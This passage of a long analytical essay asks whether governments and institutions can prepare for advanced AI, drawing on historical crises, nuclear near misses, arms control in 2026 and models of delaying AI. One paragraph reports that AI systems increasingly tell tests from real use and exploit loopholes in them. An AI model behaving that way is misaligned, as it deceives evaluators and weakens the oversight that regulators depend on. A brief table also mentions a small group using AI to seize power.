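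Ten agencies are too few to test the index in the example. Even if every agency had an even chance of meeting the deadline whatever its score, the index would beat 0.25 by luck nearly a quarter of the time. Researchers could get more data from smaller, more frequent warnings, such as local outbreaks or newly discovered software flaws. But they would then have to assume that an institution that handles small warnings well will also handle a large one well, which only a large warning can test.

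An agency that knew about the prediction might adjust its work to meet the deadline, so the researchers would have to keep the details sealed. They would also have to define success carefully. The faulty American test kits of February 2020 went out within weeks of the first warnings, and researchers who counted only deliveries would have scored them as a success.

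## What past crises can and cannot show

Until someone runs a test like that, history is the main evidence of how governments behave when the danger is large. In 2013 MIRI asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to look for past cases that resemble the arrival of advanced AI. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* summarises what he found.

### What makes a good comparison?

Sinick and MIRI first listed six features of the problem of handling advanced AI. AI could become dangerous at a time that is hard to predict, when people have very little experience with it. A good outcome may require difficult cooperation between countries and a lot of careful work in advance. Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to get it right, and the result will affect the whole world. The more of these features a past case shares, the better evidence it should be of how governments would handle AI. The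 table shows how two of Sinick's cases compare.

| Feature of advanced AI | 2008 financial crisis | Eradication of smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| **Unpredictable timing** | Yes | No, the disease was thousands of years old |
| **Little experience** | Partly, as crises were familiar but rarely so large | Partly, as some countries had already got rid of it at home |
| **Difficult global cooperation** | Difficult, but mostly within one country | Yes, but of a different kind |
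| **Careful work in advance** | Unclear | Mostly complete before the campaign began |
| **Personal reasons to succeed** | Some, for officials' reputations | Countries would save money on vaccination |
| **Global disaster if it goes wrong** | Serious, but much smaller | Yes, about two million deaths a year by 1966 |

MIRI concluded that smallpox, the weakest-link problem that governments solved, has little bearing on AI. Sinick found the financial crisis more worrying. A recession hurts most businesses and workers, including many powerful people, yet those people failed to foresee and prevent this one. Senior officials had ignored warnings from the regulator Brooksley Born, and no agency was responsible for some of the dangers. Sinick thought leaders might neglect AI for similar reasons, since people who consider a risk small may agree that somebody should handle it but not volunteer to do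 it. He called the crisis a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will succeed with AI.

MIRI thought climate change was a poor comparison because its harms will fall mostly on poor people in poor countries, not on policy-makers, and because it seems very unlikely to cause extinction. It also set aside geomagnetic storms, which start on the Sun and can damage satellites and power grids. The highest estimate of storm damage Sinick found was $30 billion a year, or $1.5 trillion over 50 years, while the financial crisis cost Americans about $13 trillion.

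The last case was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. Sinick found that leaders made many poor decisions even though they had strong personal reasons to avoid an all-out war. Even if the chance of such a war was only about 1%, he thought their behaviour was evidence against trusting elites with AI.

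MIRI stressed how shallow this work was. The findings on the financial crisis came from one book, by the former central banker Alan Blinder, and those on the ozone layer from the first 100 pages of another. MIRI called the conclusion about Cuba a guess that "should not be taken too seriously", and said it could not yet answer its main questions with any confidence. It published at this stage to find out whether the project was worth continuing.

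The list of features also assumes that policy-makers will believe AI could kill them. A minister who doesn't believe this is much like the officials who ignored Born. The financial crisis may therefore be a closer match than MIRI's list suggests, and the missile crisis a poorer one, because leaders in 1962 didn't doubt that nuclear weapons could kill them.

### Acting a decade early

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked whether anyone has ever prepared for a new kind of danger long before it arrived. For its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each of 20 candidate cases and scored them from 0 to 10. A case scored highly if people acted many years ahead against a severe and unfamiliar threat, based on a complicated prediction, while most scientists were unconcerned. Their remedy also had to be useful for little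 else, and they had to work without being able to try something and adjust it based on the results.

The average score was 5.6, and Korzekwa found no clear example. In several cases people were reacting to a problem that already existed. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, and the chemist Clair Patterson campaigned against leaded petrol after drivers had been burning it for decades. Programmers could fix the year 2000 computer bug fairly late. Other cases offered more feedback than one would expect. When the Swiss army planned a mountain stronghold against invasion, it could learn from other countries' wars which weapons and tactics worked.

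According to Korzekwa, the cases fell short mainly on feedback and on how early people acted. The shortfall on early action partly reflects his weighting, which gave those two criteria about two-thirds of the total. Without the weights, the cases scored better on early action than on any other criterion, but still badly on feedback. He offered two explanations for the poor feedback scores. Feedback may be nearly always available, in which case people preparing for AI will probably get it too. Or AI may be unusual in offering so little feedback, in which case successes with other problems are a poor guide to it.

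The best new candidate, with 7.11 points, was Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin would produce resistant bacteria. Doctors were already reporting resistant staphylococci in the 1940s, so Fleming was describing an existing problem, although Korzekwa believed the warning came more than 20 years before anyone documented such bacteria. The warning didn't prevent the problem from growing. Researchers have estimated that resistant infections directly caused about 1.27 million deaths in 2019.

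The highest score, 7.24, still went to the case of the physicist Leo Szilard, which Katja Grace had already studied in detail. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* describes how he patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, four years before anyone discovered fission, and foresaw its use in explosives. In 1936 he persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret. Other scientists took little interest for at least five years, and the first bomb came 11 years after the patent.

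Szilard achieved much less than his foresight might suggest. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's study, the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. In 1939 and 1940 he persuaded many physicists and journal editors to withhold sensitive results. But the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to suppress a paper, and its publication led several governments to start weapons programmes. Szilard and Albert Einstein also warned President Roosevelt that a bomb was possible. Roosevelt set up a committee, but it does not seem to have caused the American project's later acceleration.

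The secrecy probably slowed German scientists somewhat, but they ended up far behind for unrelated reasons. *Are you really in a race?* quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former American nuclear war planner, as saying that Szilard worked on the bomb because he believed he was racing Hitler. Szilard predicted the technology correctly but misjudged the competition, and AI developers could make the same mistake.

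Korzekwa's ranking is very uncertain. More than half of his candidates might rank above Szilard after a few more hours of research. The ranking also can't show that early action usually fails, because hardly anyone may have tried it.

### Technologies that people declined to pursue

AI Impacts' later *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to profit from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly affect others. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Korzekwa (2023) draws lessons from three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger.

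One example is geoengineering, here meaning cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit by mid-century at $1–10 trillion a year. No large country does it, because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small, and most climate scientists and some environmental groups oppose the research. Another example is nuclear power. Italy banned it, and American safety rules made it about ten times as expensive to build. The third is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines into use more than a month sooner.

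Korzekwa thinks social norms explain much of this restraint, especially when regulators enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would lose its standing with doctors and perhaps go out of business. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something good.

His main doubt is whether anybody was really tempted. If nuclear power replaced coal, the public would breathe cleaner air, but the company that built the reactors couldn't charge for it. Geoengineering is the best answer to this doubt, because a single large country could expect to gain at least tens of billions of dollars a year from it, more than the whole programme would cost. But most of the damage from warming is still to come, so the temptation may not have peaked.

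Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives a longer list of technologies that people have slowed down, including human cloning and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills some 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. She concludes that people often slow down valuable technologies out of caution, even excessive caution, and that economic forces are weaker than many assume.

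These cases are good evidence that societies can stop a profitable technology, but much weaker evidence that their institutions are competent. If challenge trials would have saved thousands of lives, or nuclear power would have prevented thousands of deaths from coal smoke, then society was restraining the wrong things. The same habits might produce strict rules for harmless AI products and none for the dangerous research behind them.

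Korzekwa also sees reasons why restraint might fail with AI. Companies can already make money from it, and many researchers have built careers on it. Inspectors may find a dangerous AI system harder to recognise than a half-built reactor, because the data centre training it could look like one updating a search engine. If one powerful system could endanger the whole world, even rules as effective as those for nuclear power would not be enough.

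### Two nuclear near misses

The main counterexample to pessimism, which Muehlhauser raised, is that no all-out nuclear war has happened. How reassuring this is depends on how close the world came to one.

On 27 October 1962, American warships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to surface near Cuba. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow and were suffering from extreme heat. By one officer's account, the captain thought war might have started and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Other Soviet veterans have questioned whether the captain gave that order.

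On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and he knew the warning system was new. Ground radar then detected nothing. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as rocket exhaust.

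Both incidents had several safeguards, which is a reason for optimism. Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation. But much also depended on who was there, which is a reason for pessimism. Arkhipov could have been travelling on another submarine, and Petrov believed that a colleague in his place might have reported an attack.

### Arms control in 2026

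Governments were lucky, but they also acted to reduce the risk of nuclear war. After the Cuban missile crisis they set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and later they negotiated limits on their arsenals. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 today.

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals. It allowed the United States and Russia each to deploy no more than 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty ended in February 2026. The two arsenals now have no binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Putin offered to keep to the old limits while negotiators worked on a replacement, but Trump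 declined, as the Polish defence site Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START* reports.

Trump wants China to join any new treaty. China has about 600 warheads, compared with 3,700 in the American stockpile and 4,400 in the Russian one, so a freeze would leave it permanently far behind. Portal Obronny adds that China promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so its missiles have to survive an attack, and telling rivals where they are would make that harder. But keeping their locations secret makes an agreement almost impossible to verify.

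In November 2026, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date and announced no arms control talks. The next day, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov told reporters there were no grounds to expect a formal dialogue, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Five nuclear powers had used the same words in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

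More modest arrangements have lasted. *From declaration to feasibility*, an analysis by the European think tank ECFR, notes that the United States and Russia still notify each other before certain missile launches and staff risk reduction centres around the clock. China has a notification agreement with Russia but not with the United States, although it voluntarily announced missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. Like technical standards, these measures cost little and serve everyone's interests. They make another false alarm less likely without limiting anyone's weapons.

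### What 77 years of survival prove

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon on 29 August 1949, which gave the world two rival nuclear powers. There has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since, but that does not by itself show that the risk is small.

If the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, the chance of getting through 77 years without one would be about 46% (0.99^77). If the yearly chance were 0.1%, it would be about 93%. Survival is thus about twice as likely at the lower risk. Someone who began by thinking the two yearly risks equally plausible should now be about 67% confident in the lower one, which is only a modest change from 50%.

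| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 93% |
| **1%** | 46% |
| **3%** | 10% |
| **10%** | 0.03% |

The record so far almost rules out an annual risk of nuclear war as high as 10%, so the gloomiest predictions of the early Cold War were probably wrong. But it can't distinguish well between a fairly safe world, with an annual risk of 0.1%, and one with a risk of 1%, which amounts to a better than even chance of nuclear war in the next 77 years. Only a record of about 250 years without nuclear war would favour 0.1% over 1% by ten to one.

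Real risks also vary from year to year, and were surely higher in October 1962 than in most other months. Near misses can add information that a count of years leaves out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were ten serious incidents, each with a 5% chance of leading to war. The average risk would be about 0.65% a year, and the chance of getting through all ten without war would be about 60%. But historians can count the incidents much more easily than they can estimate how dangerous each one was.

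### Disasters that leave no record

The calculation assumes that an observer could have seen either survival or extinction. That is a problem for disasters that kill everyone, because only survivors can look back. If 1,000 planets each had a 1% yearly risk of extinction and another 1,000 each had a risk of 0.1%, after 77 years people would remain on about 460 of the riskier planets and 930 of the safer ones. The survivors in both groups would see the same record of 77 years without extinction.

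Some philosophers conclude that people can't learn anything about their risk of extinction from having survived so far, since anyone able to check would find that they had survived. Others reply that if twice as many safe planets as dangerous ones still have survivors, people who don't know which kind they live on should favour the safe kind by two to one. The dispute matters less for nuclear war, which would probably leave many people alive. If Petrov's alarm had led to war in 1983, somebody alive today would almost certainly know about it, so the absence of nuclear war is evidence about its risk whichever side is right about extinction.

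A second problem is that people rarely notice disasters that didn't happen, which can make institutions look worse or better than they are. Sinick could study the 2008 financial crisis, but no one can compile a full list of the crises that regulators prevented. Businesses and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the year 2000 computer bug, and when little went wrong, many people decided that the danger had been exaggerated. They may have been partly right, since countries that spent much less also had few problems. Unpublicised near misses can make institutions look better than they are. The public heard about Petrov only in the 1990s and about Arkhipov's role only in 2002, so for years the Cold War looked safer than it had been.

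The third problem is that institutions can learn from experience only when harms are frequent enough to notice and mild enough to survive. Flying became safe because investigators could study hundreds of crashes and airlines could change their aircraft and training after each one. South Korea prepared better for COVID-19 because it had suffered from MERS. A country that spends heavily on a rarer danger bears the cost every year, while its rivals spend theirs on growth or weapons. If the first disaster kills everyone, no one will be left to learn that the spending was justified.

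This is a serious reason not to extrapolate from air safety to existential risks, but institutions can also learn about dangers they have never experienced. Nobody alive has seen an asteroid destroy a city, yet NASA has found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and in 2022 it changed the orbit of a small one by deliberately crashing a spacecraft into it. Astronomers had craters to study, could calculate an asteroid's path years ahead, and could practise on one that threatened no one.

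## Whether competence can grow before advanced AI arrives

NASA could spend more than a decade finding those asteroids with little risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) cites Toby Ord's estimate that the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid is about one in a million per century, which is about one in ten million per decade. People preparing for advanced AI may have much less time. Whether they should want more time depends on what else could go wrong while they wait and whether institutions would use the time to improve.

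### Which danger should come first?

Bostrom calls an asteroid strike a state risk because the total risk grows the longer we are exposed to it. Creating superintelligence is a step risk, meaning the danger comes from the transition itself, so waiting helps if it makes the transition safer.

McAleese uses Ord's estimates to compare the state risks that build up during a delay with the AI risk that a delay could remove. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe per century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and about 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. All the state risks together come to roughly 0.003% a year. McAleese guesses that each extra year of research on controlling AI would lower the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, from 50% in 2022. A year's delay would then remove some 300 times as much risk as it added. Both of his figures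 for AI are very rough, but even if a year of research achieved only a hundredth of what he supposes, delay would still remove more risk than it added, counting only the state risks.

The comparison is much closer for new technologies other than AI. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. Adding the dangers of the other technologies, including ones nobody has thought of, brings his total to about 8%, compared with 10% for AI.

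The order in which technologies arrive matters here. Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He argued that if superintelligence is possible, people will probably build it eventually, so they will face its risks whether it comes early or late. But if it comes first and goes well, it could protect them from the dangers of later technologies.

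Suppose, using invented numbers, that synthetic biology and advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) each have a 5% chance of ending civilisation when they arrive, and that superintelligence has a 10% chance. If superintelligence comes last, humanity has about an 81% chance of surviving all three. If it comes first and makes the other two harmless, the chance is 90%.

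McAleese's main objection is that bringing AI forward leaves less time to make it safe. In the example, the advantage disappears if the hurry raises AI's own risk from 10% to about 19%. If superintelligence only halves the other two dangers, a rise to 15% is enough. Institutions might also learn from an earlier, survivable danger, as South Korea did from MERS.

Bostrom prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. AI could then come later without leaving people exposed to new weapons in the meantime. Von Neumann thought any separation of dangerous from protective technologies would probably break down within a decade. Clancy replies that a few years could be very valuable if AI capable of transforming society might be close.

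### How long is it worth waiting?

A small model makes the trade-off clearer. It follows a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, and needs three quantities:

- *h* is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI.
- *p* is the chance that advanced AI causes one if people build it now.
- *g* is the rate at which *p* falls each year as research and institutions improve.

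Waiting a year lowers the risk of the transition by *g* × *p*. But something else might destroy civilisation during that year, with probability *h*. That is a loss only if people would otherwise have come through the transition, which has probability 1 − *p*. So another year of delay raises the chance of survival when

*g* × *p* > *h* × (1 − *p*)

For illustration, suppose *p* is 10%, *g* is 5% and *h* is 0.1%. The first year of delay then gains 0.5 percentage points and loses 0.09, so it is clearly worthwhile. The gain shrinks as *p* falls, and it equals the loss when *p* reaches about 2%, after roughly 33 years.

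| Years of delay | Chance of avoiding other catastrophes | Risk from AI at that point | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 100% | 10% | 90.0% |
| **10** | 99.0% | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| **20** | 98.0% | 3.7% | 94.4% |
| **33** | 96.8% | 1.9% | 94.9% |
| **50** | 95.1% | 0.8% | 94.3% |
| **100** | 90.5% | 0.1% | 90.4% |

About three-fifths of the benefit comes in the first ten years, and stopping at 20 years rather than 33 loses only half a percentage point. So on these numbers a short delay would be well worth having even if a long one were impossible. The value of *h* is at least plausible, since Ord's 8% for other new technologies is about 0.09% a year when spread evenly over the century.

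The result depends heavily on how fast competence grows. If *g* were below 0.9%, even the first year of delay would do more harm than good. The same is true if *h* were above about 0.56%. If competence is declining, *g* is negative, so waiting increases the risk from AI as well as exposing people to everything else, and delay never pays. (It might pay if the decline were going to reverse, because the formula compares only one year with the next.)

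This is a problem for anyone who wants to delay AI because institutions are bad. Bad institutions are a reason to wait only if they are getting better, or if technical research is improving fast enough to make up for them. Even if Muehlhauser had been right about organ donation, his example would have shown only how competent society was in 2014, not whether it was becoming more or less competent.

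Several things could change *g*. McAleese expects researchers to solve the easier problems first, which would slow later progress, but the field is attracting more people. Research should become more useful as advanced AI gets closer, because researchers can test their methods on systems more like the ones that worry them. But computer chips get cheaper during a delay, so more teams, including small ones with no safety staff, could eventually afford to build dangerous systems. A war between major powers would make cooperation harder.

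A government that fears for its own survival also has reason to go ahead sooner. In the forum post's example, the risk from AI falls by 10% a year and *h* is 0.1%, so humanity as a whole should wait until the risk is about 1%. A government that saw a 1% chance each year of a rival destroying it would go ahead when the risk was still about 9%.

The post concludes from this difference that if researchers publish a safety technique that lowers the risk from, say, 15% to 8%, the threatened government will launch immediately, although everyone else would prefer it to wait. But in the model, that government would have launched anyway about five years later, once the risk had fallen to 9%. The technique makes things worse only if something would have stopped the government during those five years, such as an agreement with its rival.

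### Waiting while people die

The model's only measure of success is whether civilisation survives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead asks what would be best for people already alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them, including ageing. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation.

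His simplest calculation assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 years if superintelligence kept their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then increase average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

That extraordinary figure comes from treating a small chance of a very long life as better than a near-certain ordinary one. Most people would surely refuse a 96% chance of immediate death on those terms. Bostrom's later versions make extra years count for less and let safety improve during a delay. Under most starting assumptions, the best delay is then a few years at most. He suggests developing the capability quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment, which fits McAleese's point that safety research is most useful near the end.

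The small model gives a similar result if *h* becomes the chance that a person dies in a given year, which is about 0.75% at 170,000 deaths a day. With *p* at 10% and *g* at 5%, delay is no longer worthwhile. With *p* at 20%, it is worthwhile for about eight years. Much of the disagreement about delay is therefore moral. Figures that justify launching now if only people alive today matter would justify waiting for decades if future generations matter too.

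Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of this paper and says he will consider them in later work. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. *Superintelligence 27* gives even people alive today a reason to be patient. If ordinary medicine gains a fair chance of greatly extending life, they will have more to lose from a catastrophe and less need for superintelligence to avoid dying.

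### How much time is there?

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have changed a great deal. Users of Metaculus, a website that combines their predictions, forecast when the first general AI system will appear. To count, a system must pass several tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine. In August 2022 the middle forecast was 2041. By February 2025 it was mid-2030, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed October 2032.

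Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive vary widely. Amodei thought in January 2026 that very powerful AI could be one or two years away. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress could stall and leave AI about as important as the personal computer, but they think it more likely than not that AI will set off an explosion of research this century, and that this may well begin within a decade. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, find it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. Ord, in an interview with Wiblin (2026), lists 14 mistakes people make when thinking about these dates, so nobody should plan around a single year.

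Governments' record gives some idea of what they could do in the time.

| What governments set up | Started | In effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US Environmental Protection Agency** | Proposal, July 1970 | December 1970 | 5 months |
| **International Atomic Energy Agency** | Proposal, December 1953 | July 1957 | Under 4 years |
| **EU rules for high-risk AI** | Proposal, April 2021 | In stages, to August 2028 | Over 7 years |
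| **WHO Pandemic Agreement** | Decision to negotiate, December 2021 | After May 2027 at the earliest | Over 5 years |
| **Montreal Protocol** | Scientific warning, 1974 | January 1989 | Over 14 years |

President Nixon could open the Environmental Protection Agency in five months because he assembled it from existing offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency took under four years to set up, but most countries did not have to let it inspect all their nuclear material until after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) reports that the last of the rules in the European Union's AI Act, for AI in products already subject to safety laws, will apply two years after most of the Act.

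If the Metaculus forecast is right, governments have a little under six years from December 2026. That is enough time to create an agency and perhaps to negotiate a treaty, if the talks move faster than those on ozone did. If Amodei is right, governments will have to rely mostly on institutions that already exist. If advanced AI is decades away, they have time to try again if a treaty fails, as they did on climate after Kyoto.

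### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the gap between fast technical change and slower laws and institutions. Liu connects it with the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to shape when it is new, before anyone knows what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, people and businesses depend on it and it is hard to change.

Liu, who writes about AI in robots, divides the delay into the time governments take to see what is happening, to respond, and to get help to the people affected. For example, a warehouse might use robots to move goods while its employees still pack them. Official statistics would show the same people in the same jobs, although their work and perhaps their hours had changed. A government that looked only at unemployment would notice the change very late.

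One could measure these delays by recording how long a change takes to show up in reliable data, how long a regulator then takes to open a formal review or change an enforceable rule, and how long help takes to arrive. Liu does not count a public statement or a preliminary consultation as a response, which is useful because governments can issue statements quickly whether or not they intend to act.

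Even if governments could pass laws faster, they may lack the evidence to write good ones. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly, which creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Twelve companies published or updated safety plans in 2025, but most measures to manage the risks are still voluntary.

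Testing AI systems before release has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that systems more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Regulators can't assume their evidence will improve with time if systems are getting better at passing tests without being safe. In the small model, this would make *g* lower than one would estimate from the number of researchers or the amount of published work.

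### Will richer societies buy more safety?

On an optimistic view, competence will grow without any special effort, because people spend more on safety as they get richer. Clancy summarises two economic models of this, one by Charles Jones (2016) and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020), who later developed his model with Philip Trammell. In both, inventors can work either on ordinary products or on safety.

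The models assume that each increase in income adds less to a person's welfare than the one before. Suppose that a year of life is worth 5 − 1/*c* units of welfare to someone with an income of *c*. At an income of 1, giving up 5% of it lowers welfare by about 0.053, while a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of death is worth about 0.04, so the person keeps the money. At an income of 4, giving up 5% lowers welfare by only 0.013, and the same reduction in risk is worth almost 0.048, so the person buys the safety. If the welfare gains from extra income shrank more slowly, this shift towards safety would be smaller or might not happen.

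Rich countries do seem to spend more on safety as they get richer. Health takes up a growing share of their spending and research, American firms have spent much more on complying with safety and environmental rules since 1970, and research on alternative energy has grown sharply. These are only correlations, however, and someone who pays for a heart operation gets most of the benefit, whereas money spent on preventing a pandemic mostly benefits other people. The world became much richer before COVID-19 without preparing properly for it, so willingness to pay for one's own safety may not carry over to global public goods.

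Aschenbrenner also argues that faster growth could reduce total risk. It may increase the danger each year, but people sooner reach the income at which they spend heavily on safety. If this happens when incomes are four times as high as now, it takes about 70 years at 2% growth, and a yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to about 7%. At 4% growth it takes about 35 years, so even a yearly risk of 0.15% would add up to only about 5%. The argument fails if doubling the growth rate more than doubles the yearly risk.

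The argument also concerns state risks, whereas the transition to superintelligence is a step risk, which people can't reduce by passing through it quickly. Growth that comes from AI may bring that transition forward, so people would have to become rich and cautious before it happens. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the related point that society would behave more cautiously if it could collect more of the wealth from AI before AI posed catastrophic risks.

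Clancy examines the opposite danger, that faster science brings new weapons sooner. He imagines a philanthropist whose grants make scientific institutions more effective. People become healthier and richer, but terrorists also learn to design deadly viruses some years earlier. If advanced AI was about to provide a defence, the grants might lead to attacks in those years that would otherwise never have happened.

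Clancy estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Under the forecasts from the 2022 tournament, only the risk of extinction could outweigh that benefit. In one version of his model, faster science does more harm than good if the experts' forecasts are right and the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. The superforecasters put the risk much lower, so under their forecasts the future would have to be worth vastly more for faster science to do net harm.

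The two models conflict less than they appear to. In Aschenbrenner's, faster progress helps because wealth eventually ends the dangerous period. In Clancy's, it looks risky when the danger arrives early and the defence comes from a separate source, at a time that doesn't depend on the pace of progress. In both, speed helps if it brings protection forward by more than it brings danger forward.

### A century in a decade

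These models mostly assume that technology and institutions change at familiar speeds, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up technological change. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the total mental work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. They argue that once AI can replace human researchers, it could produce a century's worth of new technology in under ten years. Progress would be slower in fields that depend on long or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics.

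"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the problem by speeding up the past century tenfold. The first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Arkhipov has less than an hour to calm his captain. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

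If technology sped up, people would still think, talk and learn at their usual speed, so history would not simply take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the past century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020 the American drug regulator met to consider the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the law required it to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology advanced ten times faster than usual, the 13 years between the CFC warning and the ozone treaty would contain 130 years of technical change.

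AI might speed up institutions too, by advising officials or checking whether countries keep their promises. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to help, but conclude that society will have to do some of the preparation before advanced AI arrives, because leaders would still have to understand the advice, trust it and agree among themselves.

### Which problems can wait for trustworthy AI?

One argument for preparing only for the problem of controlling AI is that if people fail to control superintelligence, nothing else will matter, and if they succeed, it can solve the other problems for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that this is sometimes right. For example, if AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, a large programme to search without it will soon be obsolete.

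Their test is whether anything important will happen before trustworthy superintelligence is available to help. A problem can't wait if it arrives, or the chance to solve it disappears, before then. Some work is also worth doing now because it affects when the help arrives, who can use it, and what kind of advice it gives.

| Problem | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangers from nanotechnology** | Mostly | It will probably arrive late, though a few people should study it now |
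| **A small group using AI to seize power** | No | Weaker AI may be enough, and the group would then control the stronger AI |
| **Rules for claiming resources in space** | No | Governments may soon set precedents, and the last major treaty has lasted nearly 60 years |
| **Choosing responsible leaders** | No | Politicians and company heads usually serve for years |
| **Letting officials use the best AI** | No | Security and purchasing rules take time to change |

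Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows which country will build superintelligence first, because the winner would no longer have a reason to offer them. The United States and China could each promise now to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it gets there first. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country would rather be sure of 20% of the world's power and resources than have a 20% chance of all of it.

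But the winner might also have no reason to keep a promise it had made earlier. A treaty signed in advance would help only if the loser could still enforce it, or if the AI would refuse to break it and the other side could check this beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such commitments are very hard to make credible. Their argument gives the two countries good reason to start early, even though they might not succeed.

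The test also relies on people being able to tell when an AI is trustworthy enough to take over a problem. Weaker systems may help researchers work that out, but people will have to judge that help. If officials and companies can't make these judgements reliably, they may hand over problems too early or keep struggling with ones that AI could have solved.

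## Will institutions cope with advanced AI?

People who expect officials and companies to make such judgements well can use an argument that one of their critics wrote down. In 2013 Muehlhauser published an "argument for hope", taking its structure from the researcher Carl Shulman. It has three premises:

1. Visible signals will precede advanced AI.
2. If there are visible signals, political and business leaders will take safety measures.
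3. If leaders take safety measures, the outcome will be fine.

Muehlhauser offered some support for each. Progress in areas such as speech recognition and games had been mostly smooth, so people should see advanced AI coming. Governments had acted on asteroids and were spending large sums on climate change, which threatened leaders personally much less than AI would. Leaders could find good advice by following simple rules, such as listening to Nobel laureates, and early AI systems could help researchers make later ones safe.

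He did not endorse the argument and objected to each premise. He put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals at more than 10%. He pointed out that leaders often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and he expected any measures they took to be insufficient. He collected other people's views in *Elites and AI*, and his own view was that the world's elites would "probably not" handle AI "just fine".

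Two of those views concern self-interest, on which the second premise largely depends. Anna Salamon, then a MIRI researcher, thought that people had good reason to solve the problem together because nobody profits if AI kills everyone. The economist James Miller was less hopeful, and imagined a racehorse called Recursive Darkness that looks like a poor bet until you learn that the world will end if it loses. It then makes sense to bet everything, because your money will be useless if the horse loses. Investors might think the same way about a company building dangerous AI. Unlike a bet on a horse, investment makes the disaster more likely to come soon, but each investor can assume that somebody else would provide the money anyway.

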